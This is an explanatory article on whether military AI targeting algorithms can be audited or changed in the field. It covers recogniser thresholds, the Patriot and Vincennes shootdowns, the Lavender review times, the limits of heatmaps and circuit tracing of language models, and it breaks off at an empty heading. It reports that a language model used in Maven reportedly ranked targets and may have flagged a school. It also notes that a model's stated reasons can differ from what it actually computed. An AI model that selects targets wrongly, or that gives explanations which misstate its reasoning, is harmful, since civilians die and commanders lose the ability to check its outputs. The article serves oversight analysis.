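# Auditing and modifying AI weapon algorithms in the field during combat

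## What would it mean to audit or change an AI weapon in the field?

An AI weapon algorithm is a learned model, together with the software around it, that finds, classifies, ranks or selects targets for a weapon or for the people who use one. Armed forces run such models on small computers inside drones and on the systems that targeting staffs consult. An audit examines a system's records, workings or test results to judge whether it behaved, or will behave, as it should. A modification changes either the values that users can set or the model itself. Doing either in the field means working at or near the place of use, with the people, equipment and communications available there. Whether this is impractical, as is commonly believed, depends on the type of audit or change and the time involved, all of which depend on how the model works.

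### How a learned recogniser works

In an invented example, a drone patrols farmland near a front line to find armoured vehicles. It carries a camera and a recogniser, a model that labels objects in the picture. The recogniser finds armoured vehicles, but it also labels some farm tractors as armoured too.

The camera delivers each picture as a grid of numbers. At 640 by 640 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, that is about 1.2 million numbers. The model multiplies and adds them in many successive layers, using a second set of numbers, the weights, of which even a small recogniser may have several million. Out of the last layer come a box around each object and a raw score for each class that the model can assign. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the raw scores into confidences that add up to one:

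$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the confidence. Some recognisers use a different formula, but the principle is the same. Suppose a tractor with its front loader raised scores 2.9 for "armoured vehicle", 1.1 for "tractor", 0.2 for "truck" and −1.0 for "background". The confidences are then 0.80, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.02. The surrounding software compares the highest confidence with a threshold, say 0.75. Because 0.80 is higher, the output is "armoured vehicle", with a position. The autopilot may then steer towards that position, or a box may appear on someone's screen.

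The weights come from training. Engineers feed the model thousands of pictures that people have already labelled and measure the gap between its scores and the labels. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts every weight to narrow that gap, so nobody has to write down what a tank looks like. A confidence of 0.80 can be taken to mean that the label is right four times in five only if someone has compared the scores with known answers, on pictures much like the ones the drone is now taking.

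Mistakes are easier to locate in a hand-written rule than in the drone's recogniser. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend against missiles, as relying mainly on an object's speed and heading. An engineer could write the main part of such a rule in one line that tells the gun to engage if the object is faster than a set speed and is coming towards it. If the gun fires at the wrong thing, the engineer can find that line, compare it with the logged speed and heading, and see which condition the object met. The drone's recogniser has lines of code too, but they only specify multiplications and additions, which are the same for a tractor as for a tank. The recogniser distinguishes the two through its weights, and no single weight stands for "raised loader". Being easier to check does not make the hand-written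 rule safer, because a friendly aircraft can also meet its speed and heading conditions.

### Autonomy and learning are separate properties

"AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that American definitions of autonomous weapons rest mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives an example of each degree of human involvement. A person picks a homing munition's target before launch, and the weapon follows it. A missile defence system picks its own targets while an operator watches and can intervene. A loitering munition can search, select and attack without human intervention.

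None of these needs a learned model. Anti-radiation missiles, which home on the radio emissions of radars and jammers, select targets by matching signals, and Wood counts them among the many autonomous weapons that in most cases contain no AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers or officials, note that the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns in the 1980s, and that both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats the spread of modern machine learning into a wider set of uses than those older, more bounded systems had as the urgent issue.

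Some weapons now combine the two properties. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that people launched the drone towards the station and that onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, chose the final aim point. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that in earlier AI-guided drones a pilot generally had to confirm the target, and the AI mainly helped with the last part of the flight, when jamming might cut the radio link.

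Decision-support systems also use learned models, but they recommend targets or actions to people who then decide. Horowitz and Kahn say these "are not weapon systems". The best-known is the American Maven Smart System. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, March 2026) reports that Maven merges satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons to use against them. It also reports that Maven used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance. The models on board weapons are usually much narrower, and auditing an image-recognition model is a smaller job than auditing a ranking that draws on several models and feeds at once.

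The boundary may move. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. It also describes newly revised targeting doctrine in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor them. In the tractor example, a person who gets the label on a screen can look at the picture and see a tractor before any strike, but nobody can do that if the label goes straight to the autopilot of a drone with no radio link.

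### Three kinds of audit

The simplest audit is to read the log. A well-kept log would show which picture the camera took, which version of the model was running, the scores, the threshold and the time. A user could establish, for example, that the drone labelled one particular frame "armoured vehicle" at 14:07, with a confidence of 0.80 against a threshold of 0.75. The user might also find that someone had loaded the wrong version of the model, or had set the threshold at 0.57 instead of the ordered 0.75.

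Ukrainian investigators did something similar with Russian drone wreckage. The computer modules were unencrypted, Tom's Hardware reports, so the investigators could examine the stored terrain images and the code listing the classes of object the drone was trained to attack. That list does not explain why the recognition model would classify a given image as a propane tank. Nor would the model explain the three deaths, since the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. An audit of the weapon therefore has to cover its navigation and flight controls as well as the model.

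A second kind of audit tries to explain one decision, such as the system's output for a particular tractor in a particular frame. Policy documents often mention traceability and explainability together, but the terms differ. A process is traceable if someone can connect particular outputs to particular inputs. It is explainable if someone can also describe that connection in terms that mean something to a person, beyond the fact that the two go together.

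Traceability does not provide explainability, as the tractor example shows. The log already traces the label to a frame, and an analyst can trace it more finely by covering parts of the picture and running the model again. If covering the raised loader lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.40, the analyst has linked the output to a patch of pixels, but this is still a correlation with at least two possible explanations. The loader's arm may resemble a gun barrel. Alternatively, the loader may hide part of the field behind it, and the model may have learned to associate broken outlines against mud with armour because most of its training pictures of armour came from muddy ground. These explanations call for different repairs, and the trace does not show which one is correct.

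American policy uses "traceable" in another sense. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons, has a "traceable" principle under which relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable data sources and documentation. This is closer to keeping records of the whole system than to tracing one output back to one picture. The directive also asks for technologies that are "auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which could mean a drone crew or engineers on another continent. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

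The third kind of audit tests behaviour without examining the inner workings. Someone runs the recogniser on, say, 200 pictures of tractors and finds that it labels 18 of them as armoured vehicles, a rate of 9%. This shows how often the error occurs on pictures like those, but not why. An explanation of one frame may be correct about that tractor, but it doesn't show how the recogniser will label the next one. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, asks whether good test results are enough when a system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons. That dispute is part of the question of what users can find out.

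### Four kinds of change

Users can change a setting without changing the weights. If they raise the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85, the tractor that scored 0.80 no longer triggers an output. However, neither does any real armoured vehicle that scores between the two values, and a tractor that scores 0.90 still triggers one. Users could also exclude the farms from the permitted area, or remove armoured vehicles from the list of target types for the day. Salmanowitz mentions a proposal for a more elaborate setting, in which operators fix in advance how much collateral damage would be acceptable for each military objective.

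They can load a replacement model, which is a different set of weights that already exists, such as last month's version or one that engineers trained for another season. The replacement has already been trained and tested, so the open question is whether it suits this place better than the current one.

Retraining produces new weights. Someone collects pictures of the misread tractors, labels them correctly, trains the model further on them and issues the result as a new version. Because the model uses the same weights for every class, the new version may also score tanks differently, and may even miss some that the old one detected.

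A system that learns during use changes its own weights in response to what it encounters in operation. For instance, when an operator rejects the label a drone has given a tractor, the drone adjusts its weights immediately. Two drones that were identical when they left the factory could then differ by the end of the week. Wood excludes such learning from his analysis, noting that it can lead to much deeper kinds of unpredictability. Ordinary learned recognisers do not need it, and their weights stay fixed after training until someone replaces them.

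### Engagement, mission and campaign

How much work an audit or a change takes depends on the timescale. An engagement is one attack and lasts seconds to minutes. A mission is one sortie or patrol and lasts hours, and a campaign is a series of operations that lasts days to months. The tractor poses a different problem at each timescale.

| Timescale | What an audit would have to settle | What a change would have to achieve |
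|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Whether the object in this box is a tractor, before the weapon reaches it | Stop this attack |
| Mission | Whether today's false labels have something in common, and whether the drone should fly again | Better settings, or another stored model, before the next launch |
| Campaign | How often the recogniser misreads tractors, in which light and from which angles | A new version that avoids the error and still finds armoured vehicles |

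The claim that field audit is impossible may be true of some rows but not others, and people who disagree about it sometimes have different rows in mind. "Modify" is also ambiguous, since it can mean typing a number into a menu or a month's work by a team of engineers.

### The claim that it cannot be done

Sceptics differ on how far people can audit AI decisions in combat. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed "and cannot fully audit". Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, goes further and calls the basis of an algorithmic targeting decision "by design unknowable" to the commanders who authorise it, and to the lawyers and courts that may have to judge it. Boothby writes that people can identify and learn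 from a human decision-maker's errors, but may not be able to find out what went wrong with AI in time, or at all.

At its strongest, the combined argument against auditing or changing an AI weapon in the field is that users lack the time, skill and data to do it. The reason for an output is spread across millions of weights, so nobody can read it directly, and the methods that approximate it take skill and time. An engagement allows almost no time. The people with the skill, training data and test images work far from the front, often for a company, and jamming may cut the link to them. Users who change the model anyway cannot know what else has changed without broad testing, and a unit under fire has neither the images nor the time for that. Waiting does not help much either, because by the time a distant laboratory has diagnosed the fault and issued a new version, the enemy has altered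 its camouflage and the fields have changed colour. On this argument, audit and modification belong before deployment, and users in the field can only employ the weapon within limits set by others or not use it.

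## How much time does a fight leave for checking?

The sceptics' argument starts from the clock, and for some weapons the arithmetic supports it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 100 seconds. The defending system needs 20 of those seconds to establish a track, meaning a run of radar returns steady enough to give a course and speed. It needs another 40 to launch an interceptor and reach the missile. The rest is available for human judgement:

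$$t_{\text{check}} = \frac{d}{v} - t_{\text{track}} - t_{\text{intercept}} = \frac{30{,}000}{300} - 20 - 40 = 40 \text{ seconds}$$

In those 40 seconds the crew has to notice the alarm, read the display, send the object an electronic query that a friendly aircraft would answer, perhaps ask a neighbouring unit what it sees, and give an order. If this takes 30 seconds, 10 remain for checking whether the software has classified the object correctly. Small changes in the starting figures make a large difference to the time left for checking. The table keeps the 60 seconds for tracking and interception fixed, which is a simplification.

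| Object | Detected at | Speed | Time to arrival | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 30 km | 300 m/s | 100 s | 40 s |
| Same missile, seen later | 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 s | 7 s |
| Faster missile | 30 km | 600 m/s | 50 s | none (10 s short) |
| Slow drone | 30 km | 50 m/s | 600 s | 540 s |

The weapon's mode determines what happens when time runs out. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, describes two modes for the American Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so an unfinished check prevents a launch only in semi-automatic mode. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight, which gives back some of the 40 seconds. But operators don't start at full attention. Hawley quotes an American general who described the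 problem of keeping Patriot crews alert as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot crew also had "about one minute" to decide in the early hours of 23 March 2003, when it shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives that figure and reports that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and that the aircraft had not answered the friend-or-foe query. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. The British figure is more reliable because the board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

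Ivor Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, released the board's findings on 14 May 2004, nearly 14 months after the shooting. The board concluded that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power supply failure that the cockpit did not display. The Tornado's crew did not know about it, and nobody could have found it by looking at a Patriot screen, even for an hour. The board also found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending towards its base happened to fit them.

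Fixing some of the other causes required preparation more than investigation. Coalition aircraft all used an unencrypted friend-or-foe code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The board also judged that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting is a check that a crew can make without understanding the software, but they could be killed if the missile on the screen is real.

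Commanders then tried to give crews more time to check. Hawley recounts that they had units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. A little over a week after the Tornado's loss, the system reported a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it and killed the pilot. The standby order was a field modification that introduced a hazard the tactical director either did not know about or forgot under pressure.

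Investigators later traced the false missile to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce these "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The crew saw only a missile track, but an Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley attributes that conclusion to hindsight.

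Even after ten months studying Patriot's performance in the war, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". But it could count engagements and flights across the war, which a crew could not. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. At that ratio, even a very rare misclassification will eventually show a friendly aircraft as a target. The Army had trained its operators to trust the software, a habit suited to heavy missile attack but badly suited to a sky filled mostly with friendly aircraft. A staff officer with a flight schedule could have worked out the ratio during the first week, without inspecting or changing the software.

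### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) puts 7 minutes and 5 seconds between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that. Rear Admiral William Fogarty signed the report on 28 July, 25 days after the shooting, but that time included travel, interviews and a week of hearings, so it overstates how long it takes to read a ship's data.

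The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its sensor measurements and the operators' actions at their consoles. The crew had thought they were watching an Iranian F-14 fighter descend towards them. The tapes showed that the aircraft was climbing the whole time and had reached about 12,950 feet when the ship launched its first missile. A supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators found that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

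Official accounts had already repeated that false figure. The ship's report after the engagement put the plane at 7,800 feet and descending. In the first public account, Admiral William Crowe described the plane as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. An audit that relied on the memories of people in the room would have been quick, but it would have repeated the error.

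General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, concluded that a quick look at the altitude readout on the console in front of the captain's air-defence adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser relied on colleagues' shouted reports instead. He had asked to engage at 20 miles, but the captain waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. At the recorded speed of some 380 knots, that delay gave the crew about another minute and a half, but nobody used it to check the altitude.

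A crew under fire could hardly have worked out where the military identification code might have come from. An operator had picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14s and attached it to the airliner. The tape analysis showed that he had left his equipment listening near Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had taken off from, for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply. Investigators worked this out by combining console recordings with an analysis of the weather's effect on radio.

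The 25-day investigation did not settle why the crew reported a descent at all. The investigators suggested that stress had led an operator to fit the data to the attack he expected. *Machine Failing* describes later explanations that put more weight on design. The Aegis display did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. The system may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received data on the American aircraft, which really was descending. The 1988 investigators had checked for a different kind of track mix-up and ruled it out.

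Patriot in 2003 and Aegis in 1988 ran on hand-written rules, so the weeks and months their investigations took don't indicate how long it would take to explain a learned model. The *Vincennes* case does show that some audit work that takes weeks can be done in seconds if someone prepares it in advance. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens, and the system already had the data for that label during the incident.

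### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that proposed people in Gaza as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. In an excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source describes normally spending only about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Early in the war, according to the same account, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence.

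The Israeli military rejected this. In a reply quoted by The Cove, it said that Lavender is a database "whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", that such systems are meant to aid human analysis, not replace it, and that the published figures are "baseless in fact". The evidence for the claim is a handful of anonymous accounts in Abraham's report, which came out about six months after the war began. No published inquiry has compared people's accounts with Lavender's own records, as Fogarty's team did for the *Vincennes*, so the 20 seconds may describe one officer's habit, a common practice or neither.

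However long each review really took, a reviewer looking at one name cannot learn how often the list is wrong. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a policy paper on military targeting, cites the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey for an estimate that about 90% of the targets identified were legitimate. That estimate is also contested, but it can be used to illustrate what a brief review catches. Suppose 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and 90 of those 100 are men. Confirming that each target is male removes ten errors and leaves 90 among 990 names, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 9%. Someone would have to go back to the intelligence behind each name to find the other 90, and would have to do the same for a sample of names to estimate the original error rate.

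### Attacks that could have waited

The officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was not facing an incoming missile. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a second system tracked people on the list and was designed to help strike them when they were at home at night with their families. The moment when someone comes home may be brief, but reviewers could have checked hours or days earlier whether that person belonged on the list at all.

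The same report put the list at up to 37,000 people. Checking each name for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would take about 6,200 hours in total. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day would need 39 days, and a hundred would need about eight. These staffing figures are hypothetical, and ten minutes may be far too little for a decision to kill someone. But they show that the time available for each check depends on how many people a commander assigns to the work and how many strikes a day the commander wants.

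The Cove distinguishes deliberate attacks, which staffs plan in advance, from dynamic attacks, which arise during operations, and from time-sensitive ones. In its scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, but an allied intelligence cell has already spent sixteen hours building a picture of the target's movements. Somebody could have used part of that time to check which model had produced the recommendation, what data it had used and whether independent evidence supported the recommendation. The 90 seconds would then be enough to confirm that nothing had changed.

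Haste can be justified even in planned attacks, because people move, intelligence becomes outdated, and a side that decides faster than its opponent can act before the opponent adapts. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts this speed among the real advantages of military AI. The case for haste is stronger against a mobile rocket launcher than against a building that will still be there tomorrow. In either case, a commander who hurries gives up checking time for something else of military value, whereas a crew facing the faster missile in the table has no checking time to give up.

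The 2026 war in Iran has so far produced little measurable evidence of how much time a fight leaves for checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation says automated targeting there reportedly allowed strikes at a pace that people alone could not sustain. For its claims about tempo, it cites a podcast from 2 March 2026 and two works that predate the war, from 2014 and 2016. Küsters and Conradie argue that the volume and speed of targeting leave too little time for the review needed to catch mistakes. They also call it "increasingly certain" that Claude, the language model used within Maven, identified an Iranian school as a target on the first day of the war. For this they cite a Substack post and a *Guardian* article whose headline begins "AI got the blame", which is weak support for so serious a claim. Neither paper gives a review time per target. The worry about rushed review is reasonable,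 but how long American staff spent on each recommendation has not been publicly established.

### What could a person check in five seconds?

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made that necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The organisation presents five seconds as a bare minimum and says that operators would also need training and displays that show the basis for a recommendation.

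The number comes partly from a laboratory study of drivers by Lu, Coster and de Winter. According to the proposal's summary of the research, people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and they gain little after about seven. A driver looking up at a road sees lanes and cars, which are familiar from years of practice, whereas a Patriot operator sees a symbol for a classification the computer has already made. The operator probably does not gain the same understanding in the same time. The proposal also weakens the case for its number by stating that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation.

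Five seconds would be enough for some checks. In the tractor example, a user with a clear picture could spot the mistake and refuse the attack. A user could also see that a marked position lies outside the permitted area, if the screen shows both. Reading an altitude takes a second or two, but seeing a trend may take longer. The *Vincennes* recorded the airliner at 12,370 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away and at 12,950 feet when it was 10 nautical miles away. At that rate of climb, two readings five seconds apart would have differed by about 150 feet. A frightened operator could easily miss a change of little more than 1%. Five seconds would have been ample if the screen had shown the word "ascending".

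The proposed five seconds is too short to trace a label to its cause, compare it with other sensors by radio or find out how often the model makes this mistake. Even the checklist that The Cove suggests would probably take longer. In it, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identifier and a flag for doubtful data, and the commander acknowledges each one by name.

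All the documented times in this section are longer than five seconds. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, the captain of the *Vincennes* had more than three, and even the disputed Lavender review took 20 seconds. Air defence systems like Patriot and Aegis might well qualify for the exemption anyway, and Lavender made recommendations that people then authorised. The proposal's default would matter more than its five-second figure, because it would require human authorisation for a lethal attack unless a commander could justify dispensing with it. People could then take longer than five seconds to decide whether to approve an attack, as long as the target and the threat allowed.

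## Can users find out why the system chose a target?

If people have more than five seconds, they can look for the reason behind a label as well as decide whether to act on it. Suppose the drone in the invented example has landed, and its crew want to know why the recogniser mistook the tractor for an armoured vehicle. They could read the log, draw a heatmap of the pixels that affected the score, photograph the tractor in other settings, or trace the calculation inside the model.

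The crew can read the log in minutes without access to the weights. It shows the scores but not which part of the image produced them.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each pixel by how much it affected the score for one class. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the raw score changes as a pixel changes:

$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in the picture and $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$, in this case "armoured vehicle". A toy model with two pixels and the score $z = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ would have gradients of 3 and 0.5, so the first pixel would look six times as hot as the second. In a real recogniser, the gradients hold only for tiny changes to this picture. Software can calculate all of them in one backward pass through the layers, which might take a laptop a second. But the software needs the weights in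 a form that allows a backward pass, and programs built only to run a model on a drone often don't provide them in that form.

Occlusion involves covering the picture one square at a time and rerunning the recogniser, and it works without access to the recogniser's weights. With squares 40 pixels wide, a 640-by-640-pixel picture takes 256 runs, or about nine seconds at 30 runs a second. Methods that hide many random patches at once may need thousands of runs, and 4,000 would take over two minutes. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model to the results and uses that model as the explanation. For all these methods, users must be able to feed in altered pictures and read the scores, which a sealed weapon may not allow.

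Whichever method the crew use, the heatmap will highlight a patch of the image, probably on the loader, without showing what the recogniser did with it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), illustrates the problem with a photograph of a dog, for which the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the husky map would have found it reassuring. The crew should therefore draw a map for "tractor" as well as one for "armoured vehicle". If both maps highlight the loader, they do not explain why one score was 2.9 and the other 1.1.

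Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether heatmaps depended on what a model had learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the maps at each step. Maps made with plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did those made with Grad-CAM, which combines coarse maps of features from a late layer. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same picture whatever the weights were. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

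*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how much this proved. It used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. But the paper concluded that such tests may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones, so this result supports heatmaps less than it appears to. Some newer models do better because they are built to be interpretable. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), researchers randomised the weights of one such image model, and its maps changed markedly.

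### Heatmaps on newer models

Choosing a heatmap method has become harder as image models have diversified. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight models, using the same 1,000 photographs. A method's rank on one model was a poor guide to its rank on another, with an average correlation between rankings of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On an older type of network, the hottest pixel in Grad-CAM's heatmap fell inside the box around the object 98% of the time. On one recent model designed for efficiency, it did so 55% of the time, slightly worse than the 61% for a random point. A crew whose drone receives a different type of model may therefore also need a different explanation method.

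The same benchmark measured how much of the heat fell within the object's exact outline. None of the six methods scored this way exceeded 60% on any model, compared with 18% for a random map. A low score may not mean that a heatmap is inaccurate. If the recogniser has learned to associate mud with armour, an accurate heatmap should put heat on the mud. But nobody has a reference map showing where the heat should be.

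A month later, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) described a fault that users cannot see. In some methods, the contributions of all the pixels are supposed to add up to the score, so the tractor's map should total 2.9. When the researchers extended one such method to five newer models, the totals either collapsed to zero or came out several times too large, yet the maps still pointed to the right object. A common measure of faithfulness, which compares the heat on groups of pixels with the effect of altering them, was no more informative than noise. The researchers propose a method that avoids the false totals on most of the model types they tried.

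The two papers share a lead author but give different reasons for Grad-CAM's failure on efficient models of that type. The September paper attributes it to the lack of a final map of features for Grad-CAM to use, while the August paper reports that the map exists but is too flat to locate the object. A drone crew seems unlikely to settle this when specialists with access to the code have not.

Heatmaps can also be fragile. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, cites earlier findings that changes too small for a person to notice can alter a heatmap. It adds that the results of heatmap tests depend on details such as the size of the hidden patches and what replaces them. The crew can reasonably treat a loader highlighted on the heatmap as a lead, but grounding or clearing the drone because of it would be a mistake.

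### Changing the scene

The crew can follow up the lead with a counterfactual test, changing one thing to see whether the label changes. Covering the loader left two possible explanations, a resemblance to a gun barrel or a broken outline against mud. The crew can distinguish between them by varying the loader and the background separately, because each explanation predicts different scores. The figures here are invented.

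| Picture | If the loader's shape matters | If a broken outline on mud matters |
|---|---|---|
| Loader raised, on mud | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loader raised, on a tarmac road | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Loader lowered, hay bale on top, on mud | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Loader lowered, on a tarmac road | 0.30 | 0.30 |

This method suits the field best of those that go beyond reading the log. It needs little skill and no access to the model's weights, and a crew could do it in an hour or two behind the lines with a borrowed tractor. They should take several pictures for each row, since a passing cloud can shift a score. Editing existing pictures on a computer is quicker, but a pasted loader may have edges unlike anything in the training pictures, and the model may respond to those edges. Even a clean result covers only the explanations someone thought to test.

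A program can instead search for the smallest change that removes the label. With the threshold at 0.75, the raw score for "armoured vehicle" only has to fall from 2.9 to about 2.6, and the program might do that by slightly darkening a few hundred pixels. That explanation would be correct, but useless to someone deciding whether to fly tomorrow. Rudin objects that the smallest change can differ from case to case. She also points out that such explanations don't help people combine a model's output with facts the model lacks, for example that farmers are ploughing this week.

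### Tracing the calculation

The most ambitious method traces the calculation itself. Its best-known recent form applies to language models, so it is more relevant to decision-support systems such as Maven than to the drone's camera. Individual units inside a language model tend to take part in many unrelated tasks, so watching one reveals little. Researchers at Anthropic therefore train a second model to imitate parts of the first, using units that often correspond to something a person can name. *Circuit Tracing* introduced this "replacement model" on an 18-layer language model.

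Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a replacement model with 30 million such features. For a given prompt, software draws a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others, and removes the minor ones. Researchers group and name the remaining features. They then suppress one group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

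One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a heatmap because it shows an intermediate step and the effect of changing it.

Tracing is also slow. When Anthropic published this work in March 2025, understanding one graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. Tools may have improved since, but a targeting prompt could contain thousands of words of intelligence reports. Anthropic has released tracing tools for models whose weights are public, but Claude's weights are not, so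 military staff could not use those tools on Claude, which reportedly ranked targets within Maven. To trace the drone's recogniser, somebody would first have to train a replacement model for it in a laboratory.

A language model can give reasons for its answer in seconds, but those reasons are also generated output and may not match the calculation behind the answer. If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, it would be describing one of the two routes and omitting the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues report that tracing can sometimes expose reasoning that is not clear from a model's responses. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, warn that a plausible explanation may bear little resemblance to what the AI computed. They add that commanders in wartime will not have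 time to check.

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning, as the military lawyer Molly Kovite (2019) argues in *I, Black Box*. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent. None of them mentioned the word pair when they explained their choice. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes handed back the wrong photograph. They noticed only a quarter of the switches, and when they missed one, they readily explained a choice they had not made.

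Kovite hoped that explainable AI would be easier to correct than people are. Heatmap results since then give that hope only limited support. But anyone with the original picture and the same weights can repeat a model's decision a thousand times, with a different change each time, which isn't possible with a soldier's memory.

### Do explanations improve decisions under pressure?

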